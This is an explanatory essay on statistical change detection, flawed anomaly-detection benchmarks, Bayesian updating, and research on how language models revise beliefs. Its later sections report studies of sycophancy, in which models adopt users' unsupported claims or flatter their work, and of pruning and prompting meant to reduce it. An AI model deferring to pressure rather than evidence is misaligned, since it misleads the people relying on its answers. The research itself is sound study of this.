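For bell-curve readings and a shift of one standard deviation, x_t − 0.5 is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio for that reading, so the total is the logarithm of the ratio for all the readings it covers. A total of 4.5 therefore means that readings 7 to 12 are about 90 times as probable if the level has risen as if it hasn't. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because CUSUM in effect picks the starting point that makes the ratio largest.

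### False alarms against delay

Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500, too small to see by eye. CUSUM detected the shift 60 readings later with a threshold of 2, but would have raised a false alarm at reading 112 with a threshold of 1.

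The standard table for a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5, published by the software company SAS, gives these averages:

| h | Readings until a false alarm | Readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 465 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 1,277 | 12.4 |

An approximate formula in Bourazas's lecture gives 169 readings to a false alarm and 8.3 to detection for h = 4, and 469 and 10.3 for h = 5, so the table seems sound. At one reading every 15 minutes, raising h from 4 to 5 extends the time to a false alarm from 42 hours to nearly five days and delays detection by another half hour. As with any threshold, whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm false alarms and misses do, but here the harm from a miss comes from detecting the change later.

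Each step in h adds about two readings to the delay but multiplies the false-alarm interval by about 2.7. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that no detector can do much better. He judged detectors by their worst-case delay, meaning the average delay if the change comes at the worst moment and after the least helpful readings. If false alarms are γ readings apart on average, then for large γ this delay is at least about

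log γ / D,

where D is the average log-likelihood ratio per reading after the change. CUSUM comes ever closer to this limit as γ grows. For a shift of one standard deviation, D is 0.5, so multiplying γ by 2.7 must cost about two more readings, which is the pattern in the table. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that CUSUM, with a slight modification, is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every γ, large or small.

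These proofs assume that the readings are independent and that the designer knows how they are distributed before and after the change. Hospital readings probably violate the first assumption, because a heart rate that is high now tends to be high 15 minutes later. In an example from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings cuts the average time to a false alarm from 200 readings to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the ones before it and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors. The detector in Bourazas's example also sounds after about 15 readings if the readings become twice as scattered around the same level, so an alarm doesn't prove that the level has risen.

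A threshold of three standard deviations detects large shifts faster than CUSUM. According to figures from JMP, which makes statistical software, the threshold detects a shift of four standard deviations in 1.2 readings on average, while CUSUM with h = 5 takes 2.0. CUSUM is faster for shifts smaller than about 2.5 standard deviations. Bourazas notes that factories often run both together, though they then get false alarms from both.

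### Simpler devices

**Smoothing** replaces each reading with a weighted average of the new reading and the previous average. With a weight of 0.2 on the new reading, the spike in the example raises the average only to 0.57, while the lasting shift brings it to 0.95 by the twelfth reading. With a threshold of 0.9, the spike would not trigger the alarm, and the shift would trigger it at the same reading as CUSUM. Smoothing can be nearly as fast as CUSUM when the weight suits the shift. But it has no reset at zero, so after a run of unusually low readings, the average has to rise further to reach the threshold when the change comes.

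**Persistence rules** require several readings in a row beyond some level. If each reading has a probability p of being beyond it, and readings are independent, the average wait for m in a row is

(1/pᵐ − 1) / (1 − p).

The table uses this formula for two such rules and compares them with the detectors above. All four watch for both rises and falls.

| Rule | Readings until a false alarm | Readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
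|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 3 standard deviations | 370 | 44 |
| Three in a row beyond 1.25, on the same side | 473 | 24 |
| Nine in a row on the same side of the normal level | 511 | 24 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 10.4 |

Persistence rules are much better than a single-reading threshold at detecting small shifts, but they take more than twice as long as CUSUM because they ignore how far each reading is from normal. In the worked example, the readings 1.4, 0.9 and 1.8 don't count as three in a row beyond 1.25, although together they are fairly strong evidence of a shift. The advantages of these rules are that a lone spike can never trigger them, however large, and that they are easy to explain to the staff who receive the alarms.

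**Separate levels for starting and ending an alarm** can keep one event from causing several alarms. Suppose an oxygen alarm starts below 90% and stops as soon as the reading is back at 90%. The readings 91, 89, 91, 89, 92, 89 and 94 then cause three alarms for what is probably one event. If the alarm ends only above 93%, they cause one. This doesn't delay the first alarm or make it less likely to be false, so the method complements the others. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting an alarm for eight hours could hide the alarm that mattered. With separate levels, by contrast, the alarm is ready to sound again once the patient recovers. But it would stay on indefinitely for a patient who settles at 92%, so the upper level has to be one that patients actually reach.

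### How scoring can flatter learned detectors

Many newer detectors learn what normal data look like, for example from a server or a spacecraft, and give every time step an anomaly score. Researchers usually summarise the resulting alarms with F1, which combines precision P and hit rate R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Scoring each time step separately can be too harsh. A detector that flags one step of a 100-step fault has 99 misses, even if that one alarm would have been enough to send an engineer. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* that a flag just before or after the labelled event also counts as wrong, although annotators often disagree about where an event begins and ends.

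Point adjustment, which became common after 2018, goes to the other extreme. If a detector flags even one step of an event, the scorer counts every step as detected. The reasoning, according to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), is that a human operator who receives one alarm can find the rest of the event.

A detector that flags 0.5% of steps at random, run on 10,000 time steps containing one 1,000-step event, flags about 5 steps of the event and 45 others. Its hit rate is 0.5%, its precision 10%, and its F1 about 0.01. There is a 99.3% chance that it flags at least one step of the event. If it does, point adjustment counts all 1,000 steps of the event as hits, while the number of false alarms stays at about 45. Precision rises to 96% and F1 to 0.98. Much of the increase in F1 comes from precision, because the added hits count as correct flags. *Navigating the Metric Maze* suggests calculating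 precision before the adjustment, which would give an F1 of 0.18 here.

This has happened with real benchmarks. In 2022 Siwon Kim and colleagues found that random scores had a higher point-adjusted F1 than every leading model on two data sets from water systems, as *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) recounts. Researchers then adopted several replacement scores, which Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested on 250 series with one event each. Lyu compared the best of six real detectors with random and other uninformative ones, both on average and when reporting only the best of 41 attempts. The medians were:

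| Score | Best real detector | Chance | Best of 41 uninformative attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-adjusted F1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Affiliation F1, which rewards flags close to the event | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| F1 for each step separately | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Area under the precision–hit-rate curve | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The replacement metrics did fairly well against a single random attempt. Affiliation F1 was the weakest, and even there the attempt reached 90% of the best real detector's score in only 11% of series. The best of 41 random attempts reached that level in 98% of series, which is worse than the figure of about 76% for point adjustment itself. Researchers who train a model many times and report the best run benefit from the same kind of luck.

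The area under the ROC curve is vulnerable to luck because each series has only one event. A random detector averages 0.5, but its result varies widely from one attempt to the next, so a few dozen attempts usually include a high one. Precision-based scores are less affected by luck because a random detector's precision stays near the base rate, which was typically 0.34% in these series. But on NAB, a benchmark where anomalies are more common, the best of 41 random attempts came within 10% of the real detectors in a quarter of series, even on one of the precision-based scores that Lyu recommends. Most scores showed little inflation on a set of server data where the real detectors did well, so the problem also depends on how well the real detectors perform.

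Giving credit for near misses can also inflate scores. Sylligardos and colleagues examined VUS, a popular score that gives partial credit for flags near an event and averages over a range of distances. Extending that range from 0 to 128 steps raised a random detector's average score from 0.03 to 0.16. Their alternative sets the distance separately for each event, based on how much the detector improves on chance. The random detector scores 0.04 on this measure.

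Other faults come from using information that a detector in real use would not have. *GT-PSSM* (2026) tries many thresholds on the test data and reports the best result, which is common practice, but a hospital has to choose its threshold before it knows which patients will deteriorate. The same paper notes that the published code for two earlier detectors scales their anomaly scores using the whole test set, including later readings. *PaAno* (2026) also identifies faults in the data, such as labelled anomalies that look just like normal readings and series in which the anomaly always comes at the end.

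Most of these scores also give little information about delay, as *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) observes. An alarm in the last minute of a ten-hour event earns full credit under point adjustment. For a detector that will raise live alarms, it is more useful to fix the threshold on earlier data, count each event once, and report the false alarms per day and the delay, as the CUSUM tables do. Some papers do part of this. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) still reports point-adjusted F1 at the best threshold, but also reports a version that counts an event only if the first flag comes within its first five steps. The random detector in the example above would flag an event that early about 2.5% of the time.

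## How far a model should move on new evidence

CUSUM and the other change detectors raise no alarm until the evidence passes a threshold. A model that produces a risk estimate or a forecast has to update it each time new information arrives. Every update can be in the right direction and still be too large or too small.

### The size of a proportionate response

Bayes' rule, which linked the base rate to the alarm threshold earlier, also gives the right size for a change in a probability:

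posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of sepsis, or odds of 1 to 9. A blood test then gives a result that is four times as likely in patients who develop sepsis as in those who don't. This likelihood ratio of four multiplies the odds to 4 to 9, a risk of 31%. The ratio already accounts for the source's reliability, so a result from an unreliable machine has a ratio closer to 1 and justifies a smaller change.

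Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and a slope b then measures how strongly someone responds:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio.

Bayes' rule corresponds to b = 1. A value above 1 means overreaction, and a value below 1 means underreaction. With b = 1.5, the patient's risk would rise to 47%, and with b = 0.5 only to 18%.

A model can also give the prior the wrong weight. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version by the economist David Grether that also multiplies the log prior odds by a weight, a. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, the patient's risk comes out at 57%, because the low starting risk counts for too little. Setting a to 1, the correct weight, and b to 1.8 also gives 57%. Testers therefore can't tell from one final answer which mistake a model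 made, so they have to vary the prior and the evidence separately.

For a running estimate of a quantity, such as a temperature or a position, the standard method is the Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate), with K = P / (P + R).

P is the variance of the current estimate, R is the variance of the noise in the reading, and K is the Kalman gain. Suppose P is 4 and a reading is 8 units above the estimate. If the instrument is noisy, with R = 12, K is 0.25 and the estimate moves 2 units. If the instrument is precise, with R = 1, K is 0.8 and the estimate moves 6.4 units.

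Each reading also makes the estimate more certain, reducing its variance to (1 − K)·P. After one reading from the noisy instrument, P is 3 and the next gain is 0.2. An estimate based on many readings should therefore be hard to move, as long as the quantity itself stays the same. If the quantity can drift, the filter adds variance to P before each reading, which keeps the gain from shrinking towards zero. With a constant amount of drift, the gain settles at a fixed value, and the filter becomes the simple smoothing described earlier.

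### How people respond to weak and strong signals

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) measured b in 500 people. A computer picked one of two decks of cards with equal probability. The participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck held, saw one card from the chosen deck, and estimated the probability that each deck had been picked. The researchers used 16 strengths of evidence. The weakest should raise the probability of the likelier deck barely above 50%, and the strongest should raise it to about 95%.

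Participants overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. On average, they treated a card of strength S as if its strength were about 0.88 × S^0.76, where S is the size of the card's log likelihood ratio. The table gives the answers this formula implies.

| Correct probability | Typical answer | b |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.73 |
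| 95% | 88% | 0.68 |

Earlier research had mostly concluded that people underreact. A 2019 survey of that research lists more than 500 experimental conditions of this kind, but none used a signal weaker than 60%, so they largely missed the range in which people overreact.

Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people perceive the strength of evidence imprecisely, and so adjust their impression towards the strength they normally expect. That makes weak evidence seem stronger and strong evidence seem weaker. In their model, the exponent of 0.76 has the same form as the Kalman gain, σ²/(σ² + η²), where σ² is how much the strength of evidence usually varies and η² is the imprecision of perception. With perfect perception, the exponent would be 1.

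Participants who scored lower on a short reasoning test made larger errors in both directions, and errors shrank with practice, as the explanation predicts. The researchers accept that other mechanisms could produce a similar pattern. Whatever the cause, a test that uses only strong evidence or only weak evidence may find just one of the two errors.

### A language model in intensive care

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, varied a language model's prior and evidence separately. They used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator through a breathing tube. The rest were similar patients who did not. The model read a summary of each patient's condition at up to four times in the first 24 hours and estimated the risk of ventilation within the next 24 hours. It saw either the patient's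 data alone or the data together with its own previous assessment, which it was told to keep or revise.

Seeing the previous assessment made the model's estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%, and it increased the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Results were similar for a second group of patients, for whom the model predicted the need for drugs that raise blood pressure. On the ventilation task, average error rose in all eight models that Zeng and Zhang tried, by 0.4 to 3.6 points.

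They then kept the previous assessment fixed and invented new readings that were better or worse than the last ones. A subtle change altered the breathing rate by 4 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation by 2 points and the flow of extra oxygen by 1 litre a minute. A strong change altered them by 14 breaths, 7 points and 4 litres.

| Change in the readings | Average change in risk if worse | Average change in risk if better |
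|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

The model's estimate moved in the right direction in at least 87% of cases, and repeating the old readings hardly changed it. But the model responded more to bad news than to good news. This may help explain why its estimates averaged 9.5 points higher when it saw its previous assessments, since estimates that rise more easily than they fall will tend to climb.

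Bayes' rule requires some of this asymmetry. If a patient's risk is 20%, worse readings that multiply the odds by four should raise it by 30 percentage points, while better readings that divide the odds by four should lower it by 14. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change in risk by the largest change possible in that direction, which for this patient is 80 points up or 20 down. By that measure, the model responded slightly more to improvement when the change in readings was subtle, and more to worsening when it was moderate or strong.

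That correction is too large for patients at low risk. In the example, the right responses use 38% of the room above the starting risk and 71% of the room below it, so a perfect model would appear to favour good news. Yet for strong changes, the bias towards bad news was greatest in the patients with the lowest starting risk, which looks like evidence of a real fault.

However, those patients probably had nearly normal readings, which can get much worse but not much better. Someone with an oxygen saturation of 96% can lose seven points but gain only four, and someone who takes 18 breaths a minute cannot safely take 14 fewer. Zeng and Zhang kept the invented readings within plausible limits, so many of the improvements were probably smaller than the deteriorations they were meant to match. They also didn't check how much each change alters the real risk of ventilation. The model may well be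 biased towards bad news, but the experiment can't show by how much, or whether the model's responses were too large overall.

### When an earlier estimate should count

In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data the same and changed only the number given to the model as its previous risk estimate. Raising that number from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points. For the blood-pressure drugs, the increase was 24.5 points.

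Depending on a prior is not an error in itself. If two doctors start at 10% and 90% and then see a result that is equally likely with or without the disease, they should stay 80 points apart. A difference of 26 points is much smaller, and would correspond to a weight of about 0.24 on the prior if the model's estimates were equally far above and below 50%.

Even this weight may be too much, depending on what the earlier estimate adds. A nurse who has examined the patient may have noticed something missing from the record, and the model should then take the nurse's estimate into account. In Zeng and Zhang's main test, the previous assessment added almost nothing, because each summary covered the past 24 hours and the last one came 24 hours after admission. That summary therefore included nearly all the data behind the earlier assessments. A model that also gives weight to its previous estimate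 counts the same readings twice.

The invented estimates had no evidence behind them, and the fields for supporting evidence were empty. The prompt still presented each estimate as a previous assessment, so giving it some weight wasn't absurd, but doing so did considerable harm to accuracy. The average error was 59 points when the estimate pointed the wrong way (90% for a patient who did not go on a ventilator within the day, or 10% for one who did) and 33 points when it pointed the right way.

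Telling the model to start by assessing the current evidence reduced the pull of the previous estimate by 1.4 points but did not make the model more accurate. Warning it that the earlier assessment might be wrong slightly increased the average error.

Zeng and Zhang also tried a rule that used the version with the previous assessment only when changes in the patient's oxygen, breathing and blood gases clearly supported the resulting shift. The remaining shifts were more reliable, but the rule used the previous assessment in only 5.6% of cases, and average accuracy was no better than when that assessment was always left out. For this task, leaving it out would be simpler and at least as accurate.

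These results come from eight small open-weight models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The controlled experiments used only Qwen3-8B, which answered without writing out any reasoning and performed close to chance on the task, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.54. The 26-point figure is therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included some recent large models in a simpler test. It measured how much weight a model gives its existing belief, expressed as a number of new observations. That number should equal the number of observations behind the belief. Suppose a coin lands heads in half of 64 tosses, then in 75% of the next 16. The model's estimate of the chance of heads should rise from 50% to about 55%.

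Nine open-weight models, the largest with 397 billion parameters, treated the first 64 tosses as if there had been between 20 and 53 when they were given the full sequence, and anywhere from 9 to 151 when they were given only the totals. Treating them as 9 tosses would raise the estimate to 66%, while treating them as 151 would barely raise it to 52%. Larger models were no closer to the right weight.

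In Kalman's terms, these models keep an estimate but no reliable record of its variance. Li and colleagues found that the problem nearly disappeared when models wrote out the counts while reasoning. They then weighted 64 tosses as if there had been 58 to 67. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to 64 whether they saw the sequence of tosses or only the totals, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the sequence. A system that passes its estimates forward should therefore also pass on how much evidence supports them, and let the model reason before it answers.

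### Overreaction and underreaction in forecasts

The right revision to a forecast is known exactly for coin tosses, but studies of more realistic forecasts have reached conflicting conclusions about whether models revise too much or too little.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, found overreaction in predictions of artificial number series. Each series had a fixed persistence, the share of a deviation that carries over to the next step. At a persistence of 0, every deviation lasts only one step, so the latest value should not affect the forecast. At 1, every change is permanent.

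The researchers compared each revision of a forecast with the error that followed. With Qwen3-32B, about 46% of the average revision was unjustified when the series had a persistence of 0, and 26% when it had a persistence of 1. People in an earlier experiment also overreacted most to the least persistent series. Fine-tuning the model on correct forecasts reduced the figures to between 3% and 7%, too small to distinguish from zero.

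Models also overreacted to scientific evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain type of cancer cell. The models then saw up to 16 related experimental results, one at a time, and after each one restated the probability that the hypothesis was true.

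Their slope works in the opposite direction to b. It measures how much the odds that the hypothesis is true really changed for each unit the model moved, so values below 1 mean overreaction. Every model scored below 1, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.13 when it answered without reasoning, so its revisions were about eight times too large. A version of the same model scored 0.89 after training that rewarded accurate probabilities.

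Two features of the method make overreaction look worse. Models that state a probability in words vary somewhat at random from one answer to the next, and Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this noise lowers the slope. Noise can't fully explain the low slopes, though, because a version of the Qwen3 model without this randomness still had a slope of only 0.41. The slope also excludes cases where the stated probability didn't change (68% of cases for one model), so it can't detect a complete failure to respond.

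In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that models move far too little. They took 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item from the forecasting site Metaculus and compared the change in a model's forecast with the change in the human forecasters' combined forecast. The models' forecasts often moved in the wrong direction. Adding all the earlier news made the two larger reasoning models worse, because they more often raised a forecast that the human forecasters had left unchanged.

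The models were very small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the comparison put them at a disadvantage. The human change covered the whole period since the question opened, during which forecasters could read everything, but the models saw only one headline in the main test. They also had to give their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not raise a forecast by three percentage points, yet the scoring counted even the smallest human change as a move up or down. When Yuan and colleagues instead asked whether the forecast should go up, down or stay the same, the best model agreed with the human forecasters 49% of the time, compared with 34% in the main test. Some of the apparent underreaction therefore comes from how the study measured it.

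*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) found that reading recent news made models more accurate on some subjects and less accurate on others. With news, GPT-4.1's accuracy on financial questions rose from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment questions fell from 68% to 40%. Each subject had only 25 questions, so each of these changes amounts to seven questions.

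The reported examples of harm look like overreaction. One model gave a 34% chance that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on a certain day. After reading headlines about record highs, it raised this to 54%, but the index stayed below 6,050. A single wrong forecast proves little, since an event with a 54% chance often fails to happen.

Another test is to change the order of the evidence, because the same facts should lead to the same conclusion in any order. Cheng and colleagues gave models the evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey, starting with either the prosecution's strongest points or the defence's. The verdicts of the larger models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, depended only partly on the order. Igoe and colleagues also found order effects, which were weaker when models reasoned before answering.

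Cheng and colleagues conclude that large models come close to Bayesian updating without special instructions. Their evidence is a moderate correlation between the models' beliefs and calculated ones, which can't show whether revisions are the right size. If a model always moved half as far as it should in log odds, its beliefs could still correlate very highly with the calculated ones. The calculated beliefs also depend on another language model's ratings of how strong each piece of evidence was.

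These studies conflict partly because they use different standards for a correct revision. Gao and colleagues know the process that generated their numbers, and Igoe and colleagues know how often each size of revision was justified. Both kinds of knowledge provide a better standard than the movements of a human crowd that saw different information, so the evidence for overreaction is stronger than the evidence for underreaction.

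The strength of the evidence may matter too. In the drug experiments that Igoe and colleagues used, 88% of the results were inconclusive, and in a series with no persistence, the latest value does not help predict the next. People also overreact to such weak evidence. None of these studies varied the likelihood ratio from very weak to very strong, as Augenblick and colleagues did, so it is still unclear whether language models also underreact to strong evidence.

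### Testing whether revisions are predictable

Often nobody knows how far a model should revise its belief, as when it judges an argument about values. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for such cases. It relies on the fact that someone who follows Bayes' rule expects their next revision to average zero. Suppose you believe something with 60% probability and are about to see a test result that will move you to either 80% or 50%. For 60% to be the right belief now, the move to 80% must have a probability of one third and the move to 50% two thirds. The expected change is then ⅓ × 20 − ⅔ × 10 = 0. A sequence of beliefs with this property is called a martingale.

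To calculate the score, the researchers take many questions and fit a straight line:

revision = M × prior belief + constant.

M should be close to zero. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% moves 5 percentage points further upwards, on average, than one that starts at 30%. He and colleagues call a positive M belief entrenchment, because the model tends to move towards the side it already favoured. A negative M means beliefs move back towards the middle.

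The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. A second model read the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported each answer. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for debates about values. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect may build up over a long chain. Asking the models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the scores differed clearly from zero.

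A positive score has more than one possible cause. If a model's first answers are too cautious, so that events it rates at 60% happen 80% of the time, then good reasoning should push those answers further in the same direction. The score would then be positive even though the fault was in the starting belief. The model used to rate the answers might also have judged longer arguments to be more confident. On forecasting questions, larger scores were associated with less accurate predictions, which suggests that the revisions often made the predictions worse, but He and colleagues did not find this link for decisions about papers.

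The test also examines only how a model revises its view while it reasons, without new outside evidence. A model that never revises its view scores exactly zero. Like the consistency penalty in training, the Martingale Score needs a second test of whether the model responds to evidence that matters.

Augenblick and colleagues use another consequence of Bayes' rule to detect overreaction without knowing the right answer. They add up the squared changes in a belief over time and compare the total with the fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty. For a Bayesian, the two are equal on average. A forecast that goes from 50% to 70% and back has a total movement of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, but its uncertainty has not fallen. One such case may be chance, but if movement persistently exceeds the fall in uncertainty over many forecasts, the forecaster is reacting to noise.

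They found too much movement long before the outcome and too little near the end, both in betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and in the prices of S&P 500 options. This matches the pattern in the card experiment, since early news is usually weaker evidence about the result than late news, although option prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk. Developers could run the same calculation on a model's daily forecasts. It would detect a model whose forecasts keep swinging around a sensible estimate. Those swings might barely affect the Martingale Score if the starting beliefs differ widely between questions.

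## Weighing claims made by users and other sources

Much of what a language model reads consists of claims: a user thinks the answer is B, a textbook gives it as C, a news article reports that a company is bankrupt. Claims are harder to weigh than a run of coin tosses, where someone can calculate how far the model's estimate should change. Sycophancy is adopting an unsupported claim because the user makes it, so a sycophantic model is over-sensitive to the user's opinion. A model that keeps its answer despite good evidence against it is stubborn, or under-sensitive to the evidence.

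By Bayes' rule, the weight a model gives a claim should depend on how reliable the source is. Suppose a question has ten options and a source picks the right one 90% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other nine. The source is then 81 times as likely to pick an option when that option is right as when a particular other option is right (0.9 against 0.1/9). The ratio is 9 for a source that is right half the time and 2.25 for one that is right 20% of the time. A model that gives its own answer a 90% probability and the source's answer 5% has odds of 18 to 1 in favor of its own, so it should switch for the 90% source but not for the other two.

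The model should switch even when that source is wrong, because it cannot detect those cases. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that whether a model should have changed its answer depends on the support it had at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be correct.

### Pressure independence and evidence responsiveness

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) turn the two failures into two formal requirements in *Pressure, What Pressure?*. Let Q be a question, and let C and C′ be background texts that support opposite answers to it. Let P be a message in which the user presses for one answer without giving a reason, and let π(· | P, C, Q) be the probabilities of the model's possible replies.

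- **Pressure independence:** π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | no pressure, C, Q), however strong the pressure.
- **Evidence responsiveness:** π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q), with or without pressure.

The table shows the probability of "yes" for three invented models answering a yes-or-no question. C supports "yes", C′ supports "no", and the user presses for "yes".

| Model | C, no pressure | C, pressure | C′, no pressure | C′, pressure |
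|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sycophantic | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Selective | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The stubborn model never changes its answer, so it is perfectly independent of pressure but fails evidence responsiveness. The sycophantic model passes evidence responsiveness because its answers still depend on the text, but pressure changes its "no" to a "yes" when the text supports "no".

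Evidence responsiveness is a weak requirement because any difference satisfies it, even one in the wrong direction. Pressure independence is stricter than Bayes' rule because it gives the user's opinion no weight at all. Mohsin and colleagues count a user's "As an expert, I believe..." as pressure, while Shapira and colleagues treat "A domain expert says..." as a credible source. The model can't verify either claim, so whoever specifies the system has to decide whether claimed expertise is signal or noise. A hospital tool that checks staff logins could reasonably give it more weight than a public chatbot.

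### How models respond to different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models defer to users in particular or to claims in general. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model rated most plausible. They then varied only the source of the claim.

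The models followed a user's bare opinion more often than that of an unqualified third party, such as a friend. They followed experts, textbooks and groups of agreeing sources much more often than they followed the user. They were especially likely to follow an answer from a lookup tool, and most were nearly as likely to follow it when the user merely reported the tool's answer. Models followed a source more often when its stated past accuracy was higher (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options, the models that changed their answers mostly sided with the source.

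All these differences are in a sensible direction, but the experiment can't show whether they are the right size, because that depends on how confident each model was in its own answer.

Another test varied who would see the reply: either the user, who might respond, or only an independent grader. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both versions. The models could distinguish the two, since they answered questions about the difference and used it in a side task where the best choice depended on who received the reply. So they don't seem to adjust their answers to please whoever will read them. Training may still be the cause, because people who rate answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them, and training on such ratings could create a habit of agreeing that persists when no user is present.

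The form of a claim also affects how much it sways a model. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models a note containing evidence for the right answer. The models corrected 7 to 15 percentage points fewer of their wrong answers when the note was worded as the user's opinion than when it was presented as a reference. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about sound recordings. On average, a false premise built into the request misled these models more than an open challenge such as "Are you sure?" did.

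### Less sycophancy, but less updating

Shapira and colleagues then used a mixed set of questions. In half of them, the model's first answer was correct and the claim was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the claim. It also gives d′, which treats a credible source's claim as an event and a user's bare claim as a non-event.

| Model | Followed the user | Followed a credible source | d′ |
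|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% | 1.28 |

Since half of the claims were right, Opus 5's rate of 27% means that it accepted at most 54% of the correct answers from credible sources, and Sonnet 5's 98% means that it accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. A test of sycophancy alone would make Opus 5 look far better, because it would not measure how often a model rejects correct answers. Opus 5 barely distinguished a credible source from a user's hunch, while Sonnet 5 distinguished them better but accepted most claims of either kind. The values of d′ are rough because 98% is so close to the maximum. Opus 5 may also have been more confident in its answers, which would justify some of its resistance where those answers were right.

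Attempts to reduce sycophancy had a similar side effect. The researchers tried two system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user and, on two open models, activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal values as it answers. The prompts mentioned only users, yet they also made the models less likely to follow credible sources. Across these attempts, drops in following users correlated with drops in following sources at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones. These correlations don't show how much useful updating was lost for a given reduction in sycophancy. They could be just as high if every method reduced sycophancy ten times as much as useful updating.

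The researchers also looked for the parts of the model responsible. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they estimated how much less likely 512 sycophantic replies would become if a given weight w were set to zero. The estimate for each weight is the average of

−w × ∂ℓ/∂w,

where ℓ is the loss on the sycophantic reply. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 others with the highest scores, about one weight in ten million.

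After pruning, Llama gave way to the user in 38% of its answers to new questions with the same kinds of pressure, down from 57%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. Scores on reading, knowledge and coding tests changed little. But the models also became less responsive to credible sources that were right. The table shows the average shift in log odds towards the claimed answer, before and after pruning.

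| Model | User's wrong claim, model initially right | Credible source's right claim, model initially wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.14 → 2.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

The procedure reduced Llama's response to users' wrong claims by 35% and its response to useful corrections by 53%, which is a poor tradeoff. It worked better on Qwen, reducing the response to wrong claims by 42% and to useful corrections by 25%.

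When the researchers selected weights again using examples of deference to credible sources instead of users, 39% of the 1,000 weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen, while selecting for plain factual recall gave about 1%. The two kinds of deference therefore share some weights, but well under half of those selected. Pruning had no consistent effect on flattering feedback about users' work, which suggests that flattery is a separate problem.

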